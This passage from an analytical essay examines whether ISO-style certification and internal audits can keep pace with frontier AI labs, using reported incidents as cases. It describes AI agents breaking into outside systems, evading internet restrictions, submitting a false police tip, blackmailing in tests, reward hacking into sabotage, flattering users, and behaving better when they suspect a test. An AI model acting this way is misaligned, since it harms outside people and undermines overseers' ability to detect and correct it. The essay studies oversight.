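| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 323 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 236 |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 161 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 106 |
| 15 October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 |

If Schellman had waited until the last permitted day, the average release date would have come 161 days before the audit. By then Anthropic had followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two newer Sonnet models. An earlier audit would have covered some releases sooner but left others until the next one. At this pace, each yearly audit would cover about six release dates, whenever the audits are held, and a 24-month gap would raise that to about twelve. Gomez and colleagues cite a slower pace for frontier developers, one major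 release about every 110 days, which is still more than three per yearly audit.

Counting the models released between audits can overstate the problem. Claude Opus 4.1 was a modest upgrade, and a release doesn't in itself mean that anything has gone wrong. An auditor who arrives in January can also read the records for every model released since the last visit. But some releases bring changes that an outsider should look at quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because the model might be useful for building weapons. If the audit had taken place as late as the rules permitted, the certification auditors would have had their first chance to examine how staff ran those protections almost eight months after the release.

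Timing audits to releases would also miss part of the risk, because labs use new models internally before they sell them. Gomez and colleagues point out that misuse by staff, theft or harmful actions by the model itself could occur at that stage. They find that current outside checks largely do not cover this stage.

Models also become more capable between audits. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures the length of task they can complete half of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 update, it put the doubling time since 2023 at about 130 days. Over 12 months, task length would increase by a factor of about 3.3 at the first rate (2^(12/7)) and about 7 at the second (2^(365/130)).

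Neither figure measures danger directly. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can do longer tasks may also have better safeguards. But a control that was adequate for an agent working alone for an hour may be inadequate for one that can do a full day's work. Gomez and colleagues give an example from security. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks carried out with its model. Three months later it disclosed a campaign by a state-sponsored group in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

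### How long a fault can last

A simple model can estimate the harm from infrequent audits. Suppose a fault appears in a lab's procedures and stays there until an auditor finds it. For example, staff might stop repeating a safety test after each update. Audits take place at a regular interval T, and each has the same chance p of finding the fault.

If the fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two audits, the average wait until the next audit is T/2. That audit may miss it. The average number of audits needed to find the fault is 1/p, so on average 1/p − 1 further audits follow the first one, each after another interval T. The expected delay is therefore

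T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

With p = 0.5, this comes to 1.5T, which is 18 months for yearly audits and 4.5 months for quarterly ones.

| Chance that one audit finds the fault | Expected delay, yearly audits | Expected delay, quarterly audits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 4.5 months |
| 25% | 42 months | 10.5 months |
| 10% | 114 months | 28.5 months |

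At METR's two doubling times, the length of tasks that models can do would grow by a factor of about 6 or about 18 in 18 months. A lab could therefore be applying a faulty procedure to models far more capable than those it had when the fault began.

The value of p matters as much as the interval. A yearly audit that was certain to find the fault would take six months on average, only slightly longer than quarterly audits that each had a 50% chance. More frequent audits also help much less if each one is less thorough. Suppose a certification body replaced one yearly audit that had a 50% chance of finding the fault with four quarterly audits that had the same combined chance over the year. Each audit would have a chance of about 16%, and the expected delay would fall only from 18 months to 17.4. So a lab that wants faults found much sooner has to pay for more auditing in total.

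Some of the model's assumptions are generous to the auditors. It treats each audit as an independent attempt, but an auditor who doesn't understand a test this year may well not understand it next year. In that case some faults have a p near zero, and the same people are unlikely to find them however often they visit. Surveillance audits also cover only part of the system, so p may be zero in years when nobody looks at the relevant area.

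Other assumptions are too pessimistic. The lab's own staff, its customers or outside researchers may find the fault before the auditors do, and auditors can focus on areas where they have already found problems. The 50% figure is only illustrative, because nobody has published a detection rate for audits of frontier labs.

The formula also applies only to lasting faults. A fault that affects one model may disappear when the lab replaces that model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successor came after 87 days. A yearly audit has only a 24% chance of taking place in a given 87-day period, so with p = 0.5, the chance of catching such a fault in time is 12%. An auditor might still find it later in the records, which would help the lab avoid repeating it but come too late for the people who used the model.

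### Can the lab supply the speed itself?

Defenders of yearly certification would reply that the lab's own monitoring and internal audits are supposed to catch faults, and that the outside auditor checks whether this system works. Every surveillance audit has to cover the lab's internal audits and management reviews. On this view, the auditor doesn't need to examine seven models a year.

The formula supports this reply. An automated check that ran every day with only a 5% chance of finding a given fault would find it in 19.5 days on average, much faster than a perfect yearly audit. However, the independence assumption is even less safe here, because a monitor that searches for the wrong pattern will miss the fault every day. Daily checks therefore work well for faults someone knew to look for, but may be useless for others.

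The reply also relies mostly on the lab's internal audits, which the lab schedules itself. The lab could conform to ISO/IEC 27001 with one internal audit a year, and the managers who receive the results may also be responsible for releasing the model on time. Whether internal audits can make up for infrequent external ones therefore depends on how the lab designs them.

### A proposal for internal audit at frontier labs

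Gomez and colleagues, writing for Arcadia Impact's AI governance programme in December 2025, describe a more powerful form of internal audit than the one in ISO/IEC 27001. In banks and listed companies, internal audit is a permanent department that reports directly to the board. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board or one of its committees approves it. Auditors report their findings to management and the board, then check whether managers have fixed the problems.

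The reporting line is probably the most useful part of the proposal. A safety team that reports to the executive in charge of a launch can find a serious fault and still lose the argument, whereas an audit department that reports to the board can at least make sure the directors know about it. But this only helps if the directors are willing to overrule the executives. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to stay independent inside a fast-moving company led by its founders, a difficulty Jonas Schuett raised earlier.

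They divide the department's possible work into three levels. Model-level audits examine the model and its safeguards, for example whether a test for dangerous capabilities measures what it is meant to. System-level audits examine the surrounding controls, such as access to model weights, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who decides on a release, what information they have and whether they follow the lab's safety framework. Findings go out of date at different rates across the three levels, which affects how often each type of audit needs repeating.

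| Level | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | Frequency that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Quickly, as models and methods of attack change | High; may delay a release | Every three or six months for the highest risks, with extra reviews after surprises |
| System | More slowly | Medium | Yearly for stable controls; continuous automated checks where possible |
| Governance | Slowest | Low; mostly interviews and documents | Yearly |

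Internal audit practice elsewhere is close to the certification timetable. Internal auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, moderate risks every 12 to 24 months and low risks every 24 to 36 months. Their professional body requires them to reassess the risks behind their plan at least yearly and recommends a review at least every quarter. Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly plan with periodic updates the minimum for a frontier lab. Updating a plan takes little time, mainly the chief audit executive's, whereas each audit also takes time from the staff being audited.

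They suggest unscheduled reviews for sudden problems, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. This is much faster than waiting for the next yearly audit, but Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 only 16 days after Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a review that began with one release could easily finish after the next. Continuous auditing, in which software collects and checks evidence all the time, is the only option on their list that could keep up with that pace. They also call it the least mature, because it needs specialist skills, handles large amounts of sensitive data and uses tools that themselves need auditing.

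The department can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. In-house auditors know the company and can see secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may suspect that they are not impartial. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may know less about the technology and may want to sell the lab consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in specialists. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, in which METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions instead of inspecting all the sensitive evidence itself.

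That example also shows why access matters. An auditor who sees only organisation charts and policies can confirm what the lab intends to do. Procedures and system documents show whether the controls are well designed, and interviews and incident records show whether staff follow them. To check directly how a model or technical control behaves, the auditor needs test results, logs and sometimes the model itself, which a lab has good reason to guard. Gomez and colleagues propose secure rooms, time limits and different levels of access for different auditors. They say that if the lab still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

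The amount of audit work looks manageable. An illustrative plan allots 100 days to auditing a lab's test of dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 to the filters that block harmful outputs and 80 to incident response. Repeating the cyber audit for each of the seven models Anthropic released in its first certified year would take 700 days, or the work of three or four full-time auditors. A company spending billions of dollars on computing can afford that. It would be harder to find people who understand both auditing and frontier models, and to get time from safety staff who are already busy preparing the next release.

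The proposal remains untested. It draws on standards and experience from other industries and offers no data on whether internal audits have found faults sooner or prevented harm at a frontier lab. Gomez and colleagues also warn that model-level audits may be infeasible for unreleased models that a lab is changing rapidly, which is where speed matters most. Their case is stronger for the parts of the organisation that change more slowly, but a yearly outside audit was already reasonable for those.

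An internal audit department can also get worse without anyone noticing, for instance if the board stops reading its reports. The yearly outside audit then has to catch the problem, and the 18-month estimate applies to the internal department's own failure. The certification body could improve its chances of catching it by choosing several recent releases at each visit and checking how many days passed before an internal auditor looked at each one.

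## What does corrective action require after an incident?

Labs also find faults themselves. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that their models had broken into other people's computer systems. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 27001, on nonconformity and corrective action, sets out what a certified organisation must do when something goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 contains nearly the same clause.

### The steps of clause 10.2

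An access breach at Anthropic makes a good first example because its cause was easy to find. After an outside tip in April 2026, the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including one of the company's most capable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The table lists the steps in ISO/IEC's text in order, with what each could mean for such a breach.

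| Part of clause 10.2 | What the lab must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a) 1 | Control and correct the nonconformity | Cancel the key |
| a) 2 | Deal with the consequences | Find out what the contractors did with the models |
| b) 1 and 2 | Review the nonconformity and determine its causes | Find the flaw, and ask why nobody had noticed it |
| b) 3 | Determine whether similar nonconformities exist or could occur | Check other contractor platforms for the same flaw |
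| c) | Take any action needed | Repair the flaw |
| d) | Review whether the action worked | Try to obtain a key the same way again |
| e) | Change the management system if necessary | Add contractor access to the regular risk assessment |

Cancelling the key is a correction because it stops these contractors but leaves the flaw through which someone else could get a new key. Repairing the flaw is a corrective action because it removes the cause. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but it had already been open for several weeks.

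The clause gives the lab a good deal of discretion. The lab must evaluate whether it needs to remove the causes, and may decide that it doesn't. Corrective actions must be "appropriate to the effects" of the nonconformity, which allows a light response to a minor fault. The clause sets no deadlines, though some laws set them for reporting incidents. The duty to deal with the consequences doesn't explicitly include telling the people affected. But the lab must keep evidence of what went wrong, what it did and what resulted, so an auditor can later see whether it skipped a step.

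### Harm that breaks no requirement

All these duties begin when "a nonconformity occurs". If a model does something harmful that breaks no requirement, clause 10.2 doesn't apply. ISO's shared vocabulary defines "requirement" fairly broadly, including needs and expectations that are "generally implied" by custom, so someone could argue that any company has an implied duty not to mislead the police. But under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, so in practice they need a sentence to cite.

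Two groups of incidents at Anthropic illustrate the problem. In the first, which the company disclosed on 30 July 2026, Claude models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. A lab that specifies an isolated test and then runs a connected one has failed to meet its own requirement.

It is less clear whether the second group involved nonconformities. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's access to live websites was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our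 evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have". But Anthropic stated that expectation in October and may not have written it down by July. If no rule for the exercise covered forms, the false tip was not a nonconformity.

The incident controls in the annex to ISO/IEC 27001 partly solve this problem, because an organisation can apply them without first identifying a broken requirement. It assesses security events, decides which ones count as incidents, responds according to documented procedures and uses what it learns to strengthen its controls. However, the incident controls concern information security, and the false tip didn't threaten Anthropic's information. They also don't require the organisation to remove causes or check that a remedy worked.

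A lab could instead write a very broad requirement, such as "our models must not harm anyone". Clause 4.2 permits this because it lets a lab adopt the expectations of outsiders, who could include a police force. Any harmful behaviour would then be a nonconformity, even if nobody had anticipated it.

This works quite well as a trigger, because nobody at the lab could dismiss the false tip by saying the rules didn't mention police websites. But it is harder to measure. ISO/IEC requires objectives to be measurable "if practicable" and measurement methods to give valid results, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether a tip that ended up in a spam folder had harmed anyone. It may also produce far too many cases. If every unauthorised action by an agent broke the requirement, even Alder, the stricter of the two invented labs, would have 8,000 nonconformities a day. It would have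 to deal with them in groups and decide that many needed no further action, which the clause allows.

A narrower rule, such as one that bars models from acting on outside systems without permission, would be easier to check against logs. It would cover the break-ins but might not cover the false tip, because the police website invites the public to send information.

ISO's occupational safety standard, ISO 45001, has a better solution. Its version of clause 10.2 applies to incidents as well as nonconformities, and it counts near misses as incidents. An employer has to investigate a fall from a ladder even if everyone followed the rules. A lab could adopt the same wording and define an incident as any unintended action by a model that affects, or could have affected, someone outside the company. The lab would still have to decide which incidents deserve a full investigation, but it could no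 longer avoid one on the grounds that its rules didn't cover what happened.

### Anthropic's response to the false tip

Judged by clause 10.2, Anthropic contained the problem firmly but was slow to deal with the consequences. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. This prevents further false tips from those evaluations, whatever caused the first one, but it also makes the test conditions less like those in which customers use the models.

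Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. In a statement that Fortune quoted, they said technology companies must take all necessary steps to stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair on the known facts. But in Philadelphia that was because the website's spam filter caught the tip, and a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

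Clause 10.2 would not have shortened the delay, because a lab can't react to something it hasn't noticed. Detection depends on the monitoring the lab designs for itself under clause 9.1. Labs can't rely on victims to notice incidents for them. According to Fortune (2026), none of the organisations affected by the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July had noticed anything before Anthropic told them.

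Anthropic gives the cause as "persistence", its name for Claude's tendency to work around a restriction when it can't complete a task. It says this accounts for most of the cases in the October report, which also include Claude reaching data behind a fee and getting round limits on a tool for fetching webpages. "Persistence" describes those cases well but doesn't explain where the behaviour came from. It also fits the false tip poorly, since it is hard to see what restriction Claude was working around when it filled in the form.

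The search for similar cases was much more thorough, at least for the break-ins. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what its models did, and found three incidents. That scan missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate, and discovered a fourth incident, from January, among them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The false tip was probably too minor to count, so a lab also has to decide how similar and how serious a case must be to be included.

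When Claude reviews Claude's transcripts, the reasoning in them can mislead it. Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the worst of the break-ins, and the monitor missed it because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. An imperfect search of all 481 million transcripts is still better than a careful search of the few thousand that people could read by hand.

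Anthropic has also taken corrective action. It is modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic built after the break-ins, which monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. At the management-system level, Anthropic set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards, and is establishing a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour.

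Anthropic can't properly review whether these corrective actions worked until it reconnects its internal evaluations to the live internet. While access is off, the evaluations can't produce another false tip, so the absence of false tips is no evidence that the new training has helped. Сизов reports that Anthropic does not yet consider its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

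### OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's July 2026 incident was larger. Over five days, during a cybersecurity test, its technology broke into several outside computers and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the technology was apparently looking for the test's answers. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, notes that OpenAI later raised the number of compromised services to four.

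The right corrective action depends on the agent's motive. If the agent was only after the answers, OpenAI could restrict access to them. That would not help much if training had taught its agents to seek a high score by any available route.

Anthropic had to revise its first explanation of the break-ins involving Claude. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have believed that the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed, and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Labs should still disclose quickly, but they should treat the first cause they name as provisional. Auditors should be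 wary when a lab closes its file on a serious model incident within a week or two.

In September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused tool-using work with its most capable models because an agent had bypassed the company's internet restrictions, according to *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions via DNS* (Cerrudo, 2026). Under clause 10.2, this would be a reason to reopen the July case, because any action OpenAI had taken since then had not prevented a related containment failure.

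In October, OpenAI decided to stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It replaced the live web with a cached copy. OpenAI's own agents then tested the new barriers and found holes, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. An effectiveness review is meant to find such holes.

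The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident during a cybersecurity test. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its highest-risk tests and committed to tighten controls on internet access, add real-time monitoring and reassess how it designs its tests before restarting them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has done all three and resumed most of its evaluations. Clause 10.2 doesn't require an organisation to set restart conditions in advance, but doing so makes it harder to declare success merely because a deadline is near.

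### What is a cause in a learned model?

In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace a failure to a line of code, change the line and run the program again. A learned model has no such line to change, and its failure may have several true explanations, each suggesting a different remedy.

Anthropic believes its break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. An auditor could accept the open connection as a cause, because removing it prevents the same event from recurring in the same place. But clause 10.2 also requires the organisation to consider whether the problem could "occur elsewhere". Isolating the test environments does not change the model's own tendencies, which may matter more when customers use Claude with internet access.

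Another answer is the two tendencies Anthropic identified, biased reasoning and recklessness. By recklessness it means a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both in the reports it publishes with new models. If it had treated those earlier observations as nonconformities, clause 10.2 would have required it to investigate their causes before the incidents came to light, though that might not have prevented the incidents.

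Something in training must have produced the biased reasoning, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It did find examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. These examples did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding them. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the company had kept out of training. If a fix seems to help, as it does here, an auditor should probably accept it, provided the lab records that it doesn't know the cause.

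Sometimes a lab does name a cause. In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later said it believed the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and said that newer models no longer behave this way. The first of the improved models was Claude Haiku 4.5, which later filed the false tip.

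Both facts can be true because blackmail and false tips are different behaviours, and the retraining targeted blackmail. But clause 10.2 requires developers to check for similar problems, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which behaviours in a trained model share a cause. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it has also described four newer failure modes, with examples such as altering records and hiding a code change.

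The cause of an incident can also look very different from its symptoms. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks without doing the task properly. After training on real coding environments, the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. An investigator who looked only for training examples of sabotage would have found none.

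### Can a lab tell whether retraining worked?

Clause 10.2 requires the lab to review whether its corrective action worked. This is probably the hardest step for a retrained model, because the model can appear corrected to reviewers while still behaving as it did before.

If a lab penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it may only learn to stop mentioning them. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would see an improvement in both cases, although in the second the shortcuts would just be harder to find. What a model writes can also depend on who it expects to read it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

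Reviewers should therefore measure what a model does as well as what it writes. Anthropic did this when it built a simulated version of the exercise behind its worst break-in. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models are clearly better in the simulation, but the problem remains, and the clause doesn't specify how much improvement counts as effective.

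Even a much better test result can mislead if the model detects signs that it is being tested. Suppose retraining cut an agent's sandbox escapes from 40% of test runs to 3%. A lab that had set out to stop these escapes could reasonably record the figures as evidence of success.

But suppose the retrained agent also voiced suspicion of being tested in 95% of the runs. It may have behaved well because of that suspicion, and could behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

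An overall escape rate of 3% is compatible with a much higher rate in the runs where the agent didn't suspect a test. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3% in both kinds of run. But if all the escapes came from the 5% of runs in which the agent suspected nothing, the rate in those runs would be 3/5, or 60%. Examining those runs separately would help, but there would be only 50 in every 1,000, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

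A model that suspects it is in a simulation may look more dangerous than it is, rather than safer. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might do less harm in a setting they took to be real. However, when Anthropic edited the record of its worst break-in to make it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A reviewer therefore can't know whether to adjust a test result up or down to allow for suspicion.

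Part of a fall from 40% to 3% would probably reflect better training, but a lab should not close a serious case on test results alone. It should also check logs of real use for several months, since real use looks less like a test to the model, and keep the barriers that limit what the model can do. Those barriers are easier to review because a blocked connection stays blocked whether or not the situation looks like a test.

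### What the certification body does

When a certification body finds a nonconformity, the lab must analyse the cause and describe its correction and corrective action within a set time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 tells auditors not to suggest causes or remedies, so the lab has to find them itself. The certification body then decides whether the lab's analysis and actions are acceptable and verifies that the actions were effective. ISO/IEC 42006, as NABCB reproduces it, also forbids certification bodies from recommending specific solutions for a client's AI systems, though they may point out opportunities for improvement.

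The rule against auditors proposing remedies protects their impartiality, because they would otherwise be judging their own ideas at the next visit. It is a bigger drawback for frontier AI than for most industries, because an auditor who recognised a problem from work at another lab could record it but not explain how to solve it, and few other people might know. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate its break-ins, and METR was free to suggest causes because it was not certifying the company. A lab that has had a serious incident needs this kind of outside investigation as well as an audit.

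A certification body can still usefully examine how the lab's procedures contributed to an incident. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously affect people back to the relevant parts of the management system. For the false tip, the auditors might not discover why Claude filled in the form, but they could find out who approved an exercise on live websites, what monitoring it had and why the police did not hear about it for 81 days.

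If a lab's management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, the certification body must suspend the certificate, which makes it invalid, normally for no more than six months. If the lab doesn't resolve the problem in the time allowed, the certification body must withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope. The lab can go on training and selling models throughout. A serious incident is not in itself a ground for suspension, so a lab that responded well to one could keep its certificate.

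The certification body may not hear about the incident until its next visit. The lab's duty to report changes doesn't clearly cover incidents, just as it doesn't clearly cover new models. A lab could argue that an incident it handled according to its procedures did not affect its ability to keep meeting the standard. The certification body might read about a high-profile incident in the news, but it would be less likely to hear of one the lab had kept quiet.

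The certification body has a financial reason to ask about incidents. ISO/IEC 42006 requires it to have insurance or an equivalent arrangement that covers injury, damage and financial loss, in proportion to the client's turnover. For a frontier lab that could be a large sum, and an insurer may want to know about incidents even where the certification rules don't mention them.

The rules for occupational safety certificates are stricter. Under the mandatory document IAF MD 22, a certified company must tell its certification body without delay about any serious incident or breach of regulation that requires the involvement of the competent regulator. The certification body may then carry out a special audit of whether the management system worked, and it must document the outcome. If it finds that the system seriously failed, it has grounds to suspend or withdraw the certificate.

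AI certification could adopt MD 22's reporting rule without much difficulty, but the trigger would need to change. MD 22 relies on most countries having a workplace safety regulator that investigates serious accidents. A model's false tip to the police would probably not have required any AI regulator to get involved, so Anthropic could have kept it from its certification body without breaking such a rule. The duty to report would work better if it applied to any unintended action by a model that affected someone outside the lab.

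## Can the cycle handle failures that nobody planned for?

Every duty in clause 10.2 begins after somebody has noticed a problem. The "Check" step is meant to find problems by comparing results with the plan. A lab decides under clause 9.1 what to measure, and it will normally measure the risks it listed under clause 6.1.2. An unforeseen failure is a harmful behaviour that appears in no risk assessment or test plan before it happens. The lab has no measure for such a behaviour, so a model can pass every check and still have it.

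Audits don't close this gap, because auditors work from the same plan. An auditor might ask why a risk is missing from the register, but only after thinking of that risk.

Any organisation can fail to foresee a problem, but the objection is more serious for learned models because engineers have no design document they can use to work out what could go wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, or excessively eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

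The update had gone through OpenAI's normal release process.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, run on sets of test questions | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on topics such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
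| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | How the model behaves in extended use | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off; sycophancy was not explicitly flagged |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had to choose between the good figures and the testers' unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

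Its early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had rated highly. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the A/B test probably counted part of the fault as a success.

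By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. Other changes included an optional trial phase for some releases and more weight for hands-on testing. OpenAI concedes that its evaluations "won't catch everything".

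OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it, but no release test covered it. An auditor who checked each line of the Model Spec for a corresponding test could have found the gap before April. The cycle might therefore have prevented this failure if OpenAI had run it carefully. The gap would have been harder to find if the Model Spec had not mentioned sycophancy either, because the auditor would have had nothing to compare the tests with.

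### Correcting errors and questioning the plan

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, distinguishes single-loop from double-loop learning. Single-loop learning means correcting errors without questioning the underlying instructions, as when a thermostat set to 68 degrees turns the heat on or off to hold that temperature. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68 degrees was the right setting. Argyris places quality control systems, and the audits of those systems, in the single-loop category.

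OpenAI's response contained some of each. Adding a sycophancy test is mostly single-loop learning, since it extends the list of tests without changing the reasoning behind it. Letting testers' doubts block a launch goes further, because it drops the assumption that a model must be good if its scores are good and its users like it.

Argyris also explains why organisations find the second kind of learning difficult. Senior managers can't follow every detail, so they rely on abstract, quantitative information that they can compare across the company. People close to the work have concrete, intuitive knowledge, and much of it is lost before it reaches senior managers. OpenAI's decision fits this pattern fairly well, since the executives had to weigh figures against a feeling. Clause 9.1 favours comparable and reproducible results, so applying it would also have favoured the figures, although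 it doesn't stop a lab from using expert judgement.

New controls can even hide a problem. Argyris advised a large newspaper where top managers treated each other as rivals and hoped that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry. A year later, some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were hidden within the new system. This is one case, reported by the consultant himself long before ISO/IEC 27001 existed. Still, it is a reason to look closely at the standard's clauses, three of which could in principle make a lab question its own plan.

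The first is clause 4.1, which requires an organisation to determine the internal and external issues that affect its management system. OpenAI says people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A review of how people were using the product could have caught the change and led someone to ask how flattery affects people seeking advice. However, the lab decides which issues are relevant, and the clause doesn't require it to look for evidence that its assumptions are wrong.

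Management review under clause 9.3 looks more promising, because top management can change the objectives themselves. The review must also consider changes in those internal and external issues. But most of the other information it requires comes from measures the lab already has. If OpenAI's executives had held a review just before the release, they would have seen good scores and satisfied users. Feedback from outsiders is the main exception, since they can complain about something nobody thought to measure.

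Clause 10.2 comes closest to double-loop learning because it requires the lab to determine causes and, if necessary, change the management system. How deep the analysis goes depends on the investigators. "We had no test for sycophancy" and "we trusted user ratings too much" are both true causes, and an auditor could accept either, but only the second would lead the lab to re-examine its other tests. The second is also more awkward because it reflects badly on the people who approved the launch. Argyris expects errors to be much harder to identify and correct when someone is going to get into trouble.

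The clauses therefore leave room for double-loop learning but don't require it. An auditor can confirm from the minutes that a review took place and still not know whether anyone seriously challenged the plan. Asking the lab which of its assumptions it has abandoned since the last audit would help. If it has released six models in that time and can't name an abandoned assumption, the auditor has some reason to doubt that the reviews are challenging the plan.

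### What a clean test result can rule out

Labs could instead try to make up for limited foresight by running many more tests. The arithmetic shows how far this can go. Suppose a lab runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

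p ≈ 3/n.

This generalizes the earlier calculation, in which a lab needed about 300 clean runs to support a limit of 1%. With 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model 100 million times, the tests have not ruled out as many as 30,000 failures.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures not excluded in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
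| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

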